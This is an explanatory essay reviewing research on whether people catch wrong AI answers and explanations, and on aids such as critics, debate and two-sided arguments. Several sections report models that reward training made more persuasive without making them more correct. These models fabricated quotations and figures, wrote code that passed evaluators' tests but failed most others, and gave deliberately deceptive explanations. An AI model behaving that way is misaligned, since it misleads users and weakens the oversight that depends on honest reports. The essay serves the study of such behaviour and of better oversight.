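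In all three cases, correctness barely changed but people approved more answers:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong-answer acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated wrong-answer acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it missed can't explain the rise. The evaluators didn't try less hard, either. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on programs written after it (558 seconds on average, up from 540). With the task-specific reward, they made more mistakes than they would have by guessing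 at random.

The evaluators' comments suggest why. Before training, the reading model's explanations for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. One started by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, and the evaluator noticed. After training, the explanations consistently supported the wrong answer. Both versions of the model made up evidence, but before training it was sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. For a question about open-access journals, the trained model produced what looked like quotations from the passage, with figures for the economic benefits in several countries. The evaluator agreed with the model and cited those figures.

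Something similar happened with the programs. Before training, a faulty program typically failed the evaluator's first test. After training, one faulty program passed all four of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The trained model's code was also more tangled, so the evaluators had to rely on tests instead of following the logic.

This is the most direct evidence that bad explanations become harder to see. Training removed the contradictions that a careful reader could have caught but left the wrong answers in place.

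### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the setup produced much of this effect. While trying to build on the original code, they noticed that their trained models picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They traced this to the software, which had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The model that assigned the rewards never received the story. The reading model therefore usually could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward could not favor right answers over persuasive ones. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, with roughly a third of the prompts cut short.

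Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward with full stories, a newer Llama model and reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original training it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they used the newer setup with the stories cut again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose, which suggests that the original result depended on more than the missing text.

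In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen's team say that such cuts are common in popular training software, and that they withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. The critics answer that the original paper did not mention either choice and presented its methods as standard practice. The critics are right about that, and the experiment is poor evidence about how much ordinary preference training misleads people.

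The critique is less damaging to the findings about readers. The evaluators accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers, up from 46.7%, after a model with little access to the facts had learned to be persuasive. A chatbot is in a similar position when it answers a question outside its knowledge for someone who can't check. Missing information also can't fully explain the problem, because in the simulated shop of Liang and colleagues, false claims increased even where the assistant had information showing that the product lacked the feature.

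Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unclear how many of the remaining wrong answers people would have accepted. A rough estimate depends on both how many answers are wrong and how often people accept wrong answers. In the original experiment with the general reward, about 48 of every 100 answers were wrong before training, and at an acceptance rate of 46.7%, evaluators would have accepted about 22 of them. After training, 50 were wrong and the acceptance rate was 70.2%, so evaluators would have accepted about 35. The repaired training left 28 wrong. Even at the 70.2% rate, people would accept only about 20 of those, slightly fewer than before any training.

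This calculation mixes results from different models and assumes that the acceptance rate carries over. But it suggests that when training does improve accuracy, the gain can outweigh the harm from more convincing errors. At these acceptance rates, training has to remove about a third of the wrong answers to keep people from accepting more of them than before.

### Reasoning traces that people can't follow

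Jose reported in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) that it can be impossible to check a doubtful answer by looking for faults in the reasoning trace. On 100 hard science questions, asked three times each, DeepSeek's R1 produced traces with an average illegibility score of 4.30, and many were gibberish. If models can reach correct answers through text that nobody can follow, a reader can't use such a trace to tell a sound answer from a lucky one.

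The R1 result has not held up. R1's developer publishes the model for others to run, and Jose had used a copy hosted by a company called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist ran the same test on a copy hosted by another company, Novita:

| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
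| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

Since Novita's copy also answered better, Targon's was probably faulty. Of the 60 least legible traces from Targon, 42 ended in an incorrect answer. Jose found the rerun "pretty convincing" and conceded that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, but still thinks illegible reasoning might help a model somewhat, even if legible reasoning would help it more.

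There is also evidence from models other than R1. A comment on *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes a trace by OpenAI's o3 that includes the words "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter suspects that o3's language drifted because nothing in its training rewarded it for writing like a person. Kirchner and colleagues saw a similar drift when they rewarded a model only for correct answers to math problems.

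Readers can tell that a gibberish trace is no use as a check, but nothing warns them of a gap in fluent reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a trace can be coherent from one line to the next and still skip a critical step that only a strong model could fill in. The paper objects to judging legibility by asking a strong model whether the text makes sense, since that model may supply the missing step itself. Such gaps would leave the people and weaker models that most need to check the reasoning least able to do so.

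## Whether readers notice when an explanation fails

An explanation that contradicts itself should make readers much less likely to accept a wrong answer if they check what they read, but only slightly less likely if they settle for the gist. Most experiments with chatbot text record whether the reader ended up with the chatbot's answer. Acceptance of wrong answers falls only when readers notice the fault and reject the answer, so this measure doesn't separate readers who never notice the fault from those who notice it but excuse it, perhaps as a slip in an answer they still think is right.

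### Watching people use ChatGPT

Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people over video in June 2024 as they used ChatGPT and thought aloud. Each person had to answer three questions, such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo or whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. They could send as many messages as they liked and open any sources ChatGPT gave, but could not search the web themselves.

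ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants agreed with it in 33 of them. They also agreed with it in 9 of the 13 cases where it was wrong. Their confidence in those 9 cases averaged 6.15 on a seven-point scale, slightly higher than the 5.97 when they agreed with right answers.

The participants then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or to say why its answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases they submitted the same answer. The other three went from wrong to right, but in two of those ChatGPT had given the right answer on the second try. Confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. The sample is small, but more conversation seems to have made people more confident without making them much more accurate.

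Some participants caught contradictions. One noticed that ChatGPT had said, in the same reply, that Paris had hosted the Olympics more times than Tokyo and that both had hosted twice. Another saw the date of Tesla's first car change from 2008 to 2006, spent three more rounds checking individual facts and reached the right answer. A third said of one explanation, "I would put this on my homework and submit it", but on another task noticed inconsistencies and rejected ChatGPT's answer. These people behaved as the theory of epistemic vigilance predicts, though thinking aloud in front of a researcher may have made them more careful than usual.

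### What an explanation adds to an answer

The main experiment took place in August 2024 with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, and with each question saw one prepared response from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it had an explanation and whether it had three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations (2 × 2 × 2) once. Participants did not learn during the experiment which answers were right.

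The last column of the table combines the two before it, given that half of Theta's answers were wrong:

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

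Participants accepted bare wrong answers more often than bare right ones because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test got right. Many participants probably leaned toward the wrong answer before they read anything, so the 78.2% doesn't measure how persuasive a bare assertion is. The changes between rows are more informative than the percentages themselves.

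Kim and colleagues found that when no sources were given, adding an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6, with no significant difference between the two increases. Readers who were good at checking should have accepted fewer wrong answers when they had an explanation to check, so the result is closer to what the gist view predicts.

Overall, the explanations still raised participants' accuracy by about 3 points. If Theta were right 90% of the time and these acceptance rates stayed the same, explanations would produce a larger gain, raising readers' accuracy from 62.7% to 72.1%, even though readers would catch fewer of its errors. But the acceptance rates might change, because people may treat a chatbot differently once they learn how often it is right.

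Explanations also made people less inclined to investigate. When a wrong answer came with neither an explanation nor sources, participants wrote a follow-up question 65.3% of the time. With an explanation, they did so 27.6% of the time, and their confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7. The participant who noticed the changing date of Tesla's first car reached the right answer by asking follow-up questions.

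### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, including the one about Brazil's population. Participants still accepted the wrong answer in 69.7% of the 155 cases where they saw one of these three, compared with 83.3% of the 461 cases with a consistent explanation. When a wrong answer had no explanation, they accepted it 73.2% of the time, averaged over responses with and without sources. A contradiction therefore roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation.

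By a rough calculation, only about 16% of readers acted on the contradiction. This assumes that everyone who noticed it rejected the answer, and that everyone else accepted the answer at the usual rate of 83.3%, which brought overall acceptance down to 69.7%. If some readers noticed the contradiction but excused it, more than 16% noticed it.

Readers had a fairly good chance of noticing the contradictions. The responses were under 180 words and needed no specialist knowledge, and Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to spot the problem. In all three cases, the detail that revealed the contradiction also revealed the right answer. For example, a reader who saw that skin is 64% water and lungs are 83% no longer had to guess which has more. Many other contradictions don't reveal the right answer, since both statements can be false.

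Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. Self-contradictory explanations averaged 5.13 out of 7, a little below the 5.59 for consistent ones. Wrong answers to the same kind of question averaged about 3.4 when they came with no explanation. The large gap between self-contradictory explanations and no explanation suggests that many participants didn't check for coherence. But some did, since nineteen wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when its responses were contradictory. One of them worked out that Brazil's share of the continent's population is closer to 50% than 66%.

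This comparison is weaker than the rest of the experiment because the researchers did not assign contradictions at random. The contradictions occurred in ChatGPT's answers to three questions, whose wrong answers may have been less tempting anyway. A cleaner test would use two versions of the same explanation, one with its figures changed so that they no longer matched the claim. Since none of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, the experiment also can't show whether readers who notice a contradiction reject answers that are right.

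An earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), had only 16 people in each group. Kim and colleagues report that it also found explanations increased reliance on wrong answers and inconsistencies reduced that reliance. Participants were overconfident when they were wrong, averaging above 0.6 on a confidence scale from 0 to 1. The time they took had almost no relation to their accuracy (r = 0.099). Among those who saw an explanation, people who took longer tended to be less accurate (r = −0.539), but the group was too small to show whether slow reading helps.

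### Links that most readers left closed

Sources were the only addition that made participants accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Sources alone reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%, but adding an explanation to the sources raised it again, to 76.9%.

Most people never opened a link. Each participant saw sources on four of the eight questions:

| Number of questions on which they opened a source | Participants |
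|---|---|
| None | 189 |
| One | 33 |
| Two | 18 |
| Three | 23 |
| All four | 45 |

The 45 people who looked every time account for more than half of the cases in which anyone looked. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found the same split in conversational search, where some users always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. Users kept relying on the chatbot even when they had fact-checking tools. If checking is mostly a personal habit, a suspicious explanation may do little to make someone who never checks start checking.

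When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source still usually gave the wrong answer. They were right in 37% of cases, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% for those who had none. The sources were real and mostly accurate, but the researchers had picked three at random from the five to ten that a search engine supplied, so a reader might have opened one without finding the fact that settled the question. Participants also chose whether to click, so part of the difference in accuracy may come from differences between the people who clicked and those who didn't. Those who clicked spent about twice as long on the question, 2.11 minutes against 1.08.

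Some people treated the presence of links as evidence in itself. Several wrote that sources made the answer more credible, and 29 said they had decided against Theta because it gave none. This cue worked fairly well here because the links were sound, but it would mislead readers if the links were invented or irrelevant.

### Reasons that do not support the conclusion

An explanation can also be incoherent because its reasons, even if true, do not support its conclusion. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this with 1,192 people in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024). According to one headline in the study, the broadcaster Newsmax planned an expansion to capitalize on support for Donald Trump. The explanation given was that the headline was true because Newsmax had vocally supported Trump and hired his former campaign manager. Neither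 point shows that Newsmax was planning to expand.

Participants saw 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia. They rated each from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read a verdict from an AI system, and could then change their rating. Some participants were told only "this is true" or "this is false", while others also got a reason. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Unlike Kim and colleagues' experiment, this design separates what people already believed from how the AI changed their beliefs, because they rated each statement before seeing the verdict.

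Wrong verdicts with an explanation changed people's beliefs more than wrong verdicts alone, and more than correct verdicts with an honest explanation. Readers found explanations less credible when the reasons did not support the verdict, so they seem to respond to the logic of an argument. But scoring well on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether someone resists the first answer that comes to mind, did not necessarily protect people from being misled.

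The researchers judged by hand whether each explanation supported its verdict. They also had GPT-4 estimate how likely the general public was to believe that each reason supported it. If the finding about logic depends on those estimates, it partly shows that people are less persuaded by reasons they would find weak, which is nearly true by definition. It would then give little evidence that readers can spot a bad inference that looks good.

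One of the paper's printed examples also seems to have its labels reversed. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true, labels an explanation about matte black paint as honest, and labels the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange. The mistake doesn't affect the results if it is only in the printed example, but if it is in the data, the analysis scored one of the 28 trivia statements backwards.

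The explanations came from GPT-3, and the researchers selected the better ones to study how deceptive explanations work at their best. An unfiltered set would have contained more nonsense for readers to catch. Current models write more coherently than GPT-3 did, so the selected set is probably closer to what people read now.

### Length, warmth and form

Explanations can also gain credibility from features unrelated to the reasons they give. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answer was to be right. The questions came from an exam-style benchmark and a trivia collection, and the models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. On the benchmark questions, the explanations were post hoc, because the models chose an answer first and explained it in reply to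 a second prompt.

Readers overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers had the models write nine versions of each explanation, combining three lengths with three degrees of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made readers more confident, even though the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, and the researchers expected them to rely more on the explanation than on their own knowledge. The questions were harder for the models than a typical sample because the researchers had picked them to cover a wide range of model confidence. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its set right and PaLM 2 got 50%, so the overestimates may be smaller for questions that models usually answer correctly.

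Steyvers and colleagues distinguish two ways readers can fall short of the model. The calibration gap concerns how far confidence differs from accuracy, and the discrimination gap concerns how well someone can tell right answers from wrong ones. A reader who lowers every estimate by 20 points may become better calibrated but will be no better at picking out the errors. They found both gaps in their experiments, so the model's internal probabilities were a better guide to which answers were wrong than readers' judgments based on the explanations.

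A friendly manner has a similar effect. Yazan and colleagues found that people agreed more with a chatbot's incorrect answers when it was warm. In an article for Penn State, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that users trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational. The researchers said this held even for information that was "ridiculously wrong". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people routinely compare claims with what they know, unless conversation makes them less careful than print does.

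Even people whose task is to find errors can start to judge answers by their form. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had evaluators assess answers from several models in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong answers that were well formed. They also confused separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance. Because the tasks and scoring methods both changed between rounds, the study can't isolate what caused this shift, but it suggests that careful readers may become less careful as they assess more answers.

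### Small and large fabrications

Readers notice errors more easily when an explanation departs further from the truth. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people genuine answers, answers with minor fabrications and answers with major ones. On average, participants rated the genuine answers as most accurate and those with major fabrications as least accurate. A small fabrication leaves most of the answer intact, so it has fewer chances to conflict with something the reader knows. The Moses question similarly sounds right even to people who know that Noah, not Moses, took the animals onto the ark.

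The experiment also tested the effect of warning people that the answers might be inaccurate. The warning lowered the perceived accuracy of fabricated answers but did not significantly affect genuine ones. This is a better result than in the classic reading experiments, where students searching for contradictions also reported some in sound texts. It also suggests that people can notice more than they usually do, since they weren't told which answers were false.

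### Unnoticed, excused or rejected

Acceptance rates alone can't separate readers who miss a fault from those who notice it but excuse it. The older reading experiments help a little because the researchers asked readers directly for the fault. Students whom Glenberg and colleagues told to look for contradictions found 65% of them, while only about 16% of Kim and colleagues' readers seem to have noticed one and rejected the answer. The texts and the people were different, so the gap is only suggestive. Some of it probably comes from readers who weren't looking for contradictions, and the rest could come from readers who saw that the figures didn't match but assumed the answer was right anyway.

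Readers can easily excuse a contradiction when the explanation includes an apparent reason for it. ChatGPT argued that skin contains more water than the lungs, but gave figures showing the opposite, then mentioned the air-filled spaces in the lungs. A reader who noticed the figures could take this as a technical reason why they did not count. To distinguish such readers from those who noticed nothing, researchers would have to ask everyone whether any two statements in the text conflicted. They would have to ask after readers had answered, because asking beforehand would turn the task into a search for errors.

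People react differently to obvious nonsense. Di Lodovico (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, describes reactions to ChatGPT's nonsensical hallucinations, including an uncanny feeling that something was alien and yet extremely human-like. People who feel this have noticed that something is wrong. As models write less nonsense, readers will have fewer reminders that a chatbot can fail.

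The gist view explains the effects of length and warmth, and the high ratings readers gave to self-refuting arguments. It explains less well why acceptance fell 13.6 points when explanations contradicted themselves, and why people rated major fabrications below minor ones. Those results fit the other view, that readers compare statements with each other and with what they know, but compare too few to catch most faults.

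Defenders of epistemic vigilance can also object that the participants had little reason to care. Kim and colleagues paid everyone $3.75, and nobody stood to lose anything by being wrong. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading experiments earned more for correct judgments, and they seem to have made more use of contradictions. They accepted fewer than half of the wrong answers when the model's arguments often contradicted themselves. The money may have helped them act on faults they could see, but once those faults were gone, they accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers even with the passage in front of them.

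## What helps readers catch a bad explanation

When an explanation has no visible fault, readers need information from outside it to judge whether it is right. This could be an argument against the answer, a pointer to a specific mistake, a sign that the model gives a different answer when asked again, or the evidence itself. A good aid makes readers accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject more right ones.

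### Reasons for and against an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, had 125 people judge answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so the researchers expected them to follow a solution but not to find one themselves. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

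| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Reasons why it is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of R1's reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, two-sided explanations raised people's acceptance of right answers and lowered their acceptance of wrong ones. Summaries of the trace did the same, though by less. People who saw the full trace judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as people who saw both sides. These results, from the paper's table, don't support its conclusion that only two-sided explanations made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

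The benefit of two-sided explanations is also uncertain. The percentages for wrong answers are consistent with 52 acceptances out of 96 with no explanation and 45 out of 96 with reasons on both sides. That is a difference of 7.3 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much such a difference typically varies by chance, is √(0.542 × 0.458/96 + 0.469 × 0.531/96), or about 7.2 points. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they rule out chance, and this difference is about one standard error. Even the larger gap between one-sided and two-sided explanations, 11.1 points, is only about 1.6 standard errors. Each person judged four wrong answers, so the judgments aren't fully independent, which probably makes the real uncertainty larger.

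The paper also reports that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", defined as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in its own figures, this share was highest with no explanation (47.3%) and lower with one-sided explanations (43.9%) and traces (41.9%). The evidence that one-sided explanations did harm is a 3.8-point rise in acceptance of wrong answers, which could easily be due to chance.

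One printed example shows a weakness in how the researchers produced the opposing reasons. They told the model that wrote the explanations to argue for and against each answer, whether it was right or wrong. R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the reasons against its answer were that someone might misapply a symmetry rule, forget a factor of one half or get −1 instead of 1. R1 had made none of these mistakes. Listing possible mistakes may encourage caution, but it doesn't help a reader find the error in a particular solution.

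People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. A model other than R1 wrote one-sided explanations from the question and the answer alone, yet people said these helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for R1's actual trace. People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found a trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%).

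### Opposing arguments compared with source passages

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues compared two-sided arguments with the evidence itself. Their 80 participants each judged 20 claims, half of them false, that other people had written from Wikipedia to fool fact-checkers. ChatGPT's explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often participants were right on the claims ChatGPT got right and on those it got wrong. The claims are split the same way for groups that never saw ChatGPT's verdict.

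| What participants saw | Correct where ChatGPT was right | Correct where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were about equally accurate with the explanation (74%) and the passages (73%), but they took 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanation and 2.53 with the passages. The explanation was less helpful than the passages only where ChatGPT was wrong. Two-sided arguments reduced people's mistakes in those cases but led to more mistakes where ChatGPT was right.

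Whether two-sided explanations help overall depends on how often the model is right. Compared with ordinary explanations, they lowered people's accuracy by 14 points when ChatGPT was right and raised it by 21 when it was wrong. If ChatGPT is right on a share *a* of claims, the two effects cancel when 14*a* = 21(1 − *a*), which gives *a* = 60%. People do better with two-sided explanations below that threshold and with ordinary ones above it. The same calculation for passages gives about 70%. These thresholds assume that people would behave the same way with a more or less reliable model, and they count every mistake equally. Someone for whom accepting a false claim is much worse than rejecting a true one is better off with two-sided explanations at higher reliability too. Palod and colleagues made half of their answers wrong, which favored two-sided explanations.

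People who saw ChatGPT's arguments both for and against a claim most often went by which argument seemed stronger (41.8% of the reasons they gave). This can mislead them because a model may invent facts for the weaker side. For the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, ChatGPT's argument against it correctly gave his rank as fifth, but its argument in favor repeated "third" and cited Wikipedia. In another 26.9% of cases, people relied on the two arguments reaching the same verdict, which happened because ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the side it had been given. This clue would disappear if a model could argue well for any claim.

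Contradictions also helped some readers catch wrong explanations. When people judged a claim correctly despite a wrong explanation, 40.7% of the reasons they gave were that the explanation contradicted itself. One claim, for example, was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT labeled it false, but its explanation placed his death in Massachusetts and his burial in the Bronx. One participant remarked that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. These reasons come only from readers who judged correctly, and when the explanation was wrong, 65% of judgments still followed it.

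When ChatGPT was wrong, people's accuracy fell from 54% with the passages alone to 43% with both the passages and the explanation. The groups were too small to be sure of this drop, but Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added explanations to source links. People given both seem to have used the passages, since they spent 2.7 minutes on each claim.

### Two models in debate

A pair of opposing arguments is a debate in which each side gets one turn. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed longer debates, in which two AI systems rebut each other and a person decides which is right. They hoped this would let people supervise systems that know more than the people do. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

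The first tests with people were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) used one argument per side, and *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals. Professional writers, not models, wrote the arguments, which were about short stories that the judges could skim for up to five minutes. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship. The false answer was that it wanted to deliver its passengers unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending this answer argued that the ship's masters were probably bounty hunters, because bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The rebuttal was that the story mentions no bounty hunters.

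In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used stories from the same collection but did not let the judges see them. Language models with access to the story argued for the two answers. They could quote from the story, and software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text. For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, a model that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

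Two later experiments measured what people believed before and after an AI debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested claims about COVID-19 on 68 people, half of them skeptical of mainstream views, and gave the models reference sources to cite. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments as topics. Its debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no special access to the facts.

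| Subject | Accuracy with a single adviser | Accuracy with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Stories that judges could skim | Not tested | 74.8% → 72.2% |
| Stories that judges could not see | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| COVID-19 claims | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Little-known developments | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

In the two rows about stories, the first figure comes from judging without any arguments. In the other two rows, it comes from the same people before they read any arguments.

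The results for stories differ mainly because the judges had different access to the evidence. Parrish's judges could look for the answer themselves, so other people's arguments added little. Khan's judges knew only what the debaters told them, and the verified quotations were their only reliable evidence of what the story said. Khan and colleagues say their findings are limited to debates in which the models can show verified evidence, because without it the debater with the wrong answer could make up another story. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the relevant quotations the two opponents find, rather than from their arguments.

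Khan and colleagues also found that selecting the most persuasive arguments made language models acting as judges more accurate with debates but less accurate with a single adviser. A chatbot that explains its own answer is in the position of the single adviser.

In the COVID-19 experiment, when people started with the right answer and a single adviser argued for a wrong one, only 49.3% still had the right answer at the end. Debate protected people with mainstream views in particular. Rahman and colleagues found that these people went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates but 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

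Part of the 16.3-point gain in the last row may come from people who gave up a false belief and then guessed, which would move them toward 50%. The debate group started below 50%, partly because the researchers had balanced the groups so that about half of the participants held a mistaken general belief about the topic. The group still finished above 50%, at 57.6%, but this is only 8.8 points above the single-adviser group, or about 1.2 standard errors with the group sizes of 92 and 80 that the percentages imply. Carro and colleagues did find a statistically significant improvement within the debate group, so debate without verified quotations may help, but the evidence is weak. When language models replaced the human judges, the results were mixed, and in most settings debate didn't help.

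Some evidence also goes against the assumption that lies are harder to defend. In experiments from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models argued for true or false claims in conversations with people. When people had little confidence in their own answer, true and false claims were equally persuasive. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only when people were already confident of the truth. These conversations had no opponent to point out the lie, so they don't refute the case for debate. The result still matters because the people who know least about a question are also the most likely to ask a chatbot.

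### Critics that point to a specific mistake

A critic is a model that reads an answer and describes what is wrong with it. If the critic points to a particular sentence, the reader can check that sentence, which is easier than deciding which of two essays sounds better.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether criticisms written by a model help people find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. In a typical case, a summary placed a story about "Minecraft Steve" in a medieval kingdom, and the right criticism was that the story was set in a video game. To measure how many flaws people missed, the researchers had some participants write misleading summaries with a flaw that was hard to see. Other participants then listed the flaws they found in these summaries, with or without eight of the model's criticisms.

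People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% of the time without it. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference is about two and a half times its own standard error, which is much stronger evidence than the result for two-sided explanations. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when the model had helped and 73% when it had not. The model's help therefore hardly changed the proportion of invalid criticisms, but it raised their number because people wrote more criticisms overall. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

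Saunders and colleagues also suspect that their models' critiques left out relevant information the models had about whether an answer was flawed. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. Du and Hu similarly found that models detect that a problem is impossible and answer it anyway.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, and trained a critic called CriticGPT on people's ratings of its reviews. One program was supposed to open files only inside the folder "/safedir", but it only checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT detected that files in a folder such as "/safedir2" would also pass the check. It found substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' experience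 with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review. For naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to people's in 63% of comparisons.

CriticGPT also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people did. When the researchers made it list more problems, it caught more real bugs but also raised more false alarms. Contractors who started with CriticGPT's review and deleted or edited its comments achieved the best balance. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than contractors working without it.

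McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. In 24% of the cases where the critic reported a problem, a second rater agreed that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critic, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This doesn't show that a critic makes someone four times as likely to find the fault in a given answer, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% comes from a re-rating without any such selection. Part of the difference therefore comes from the critic choosing which answers people should look at again, which is useful in itself. The second raters could also have been persuaded by incorrect criticism. In the other 76% of flagged cases, they did not find the problem that serious.

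More recent projects look for errors in harder material. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides annotated errors for testing critics. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) counts how often a model finds a known error in a paper, using other language models to judge whether it did. The paper acknowledges that it has no firm standard for false alarms, since a complaint nobody has made before may still be correct. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) plants errors in manuscripts so that it is clear what a critic should find. Planted errors may not resemble the ones models make, and McAleese and colleagues see the same limitation in the bugs they inserted.

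Readers can ask a chatbot to criticize an answer, and it's probably better to use a different chatbot from the one that wrote it. *ACT as Human* (2025), which used models to check the labels that models had given to data, got better results when one model criticized another than when a model criticized itself. The paper suggests that models tend to favor their own output.

### Asking the same question several times

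Software can also look for invention without knowing the right answer. If a model has learned a fact well, the correct answer gets most of the probability, and repeated answers agree. If it has not, the probability is spread over many answers that would all look normal, such as the 365 possible birthdays, and repeated answers differ. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) uses this to check chatbots whose internal workings are not public, and it needs no database of facts. *SAC3* (2023) describes the usual procedure:

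1. Ask the question with little randomness and keep the answer.
2. Ask it several more times with more randomness.
3. Compare each new answer with the original, by wording or by whether one follows from the other.
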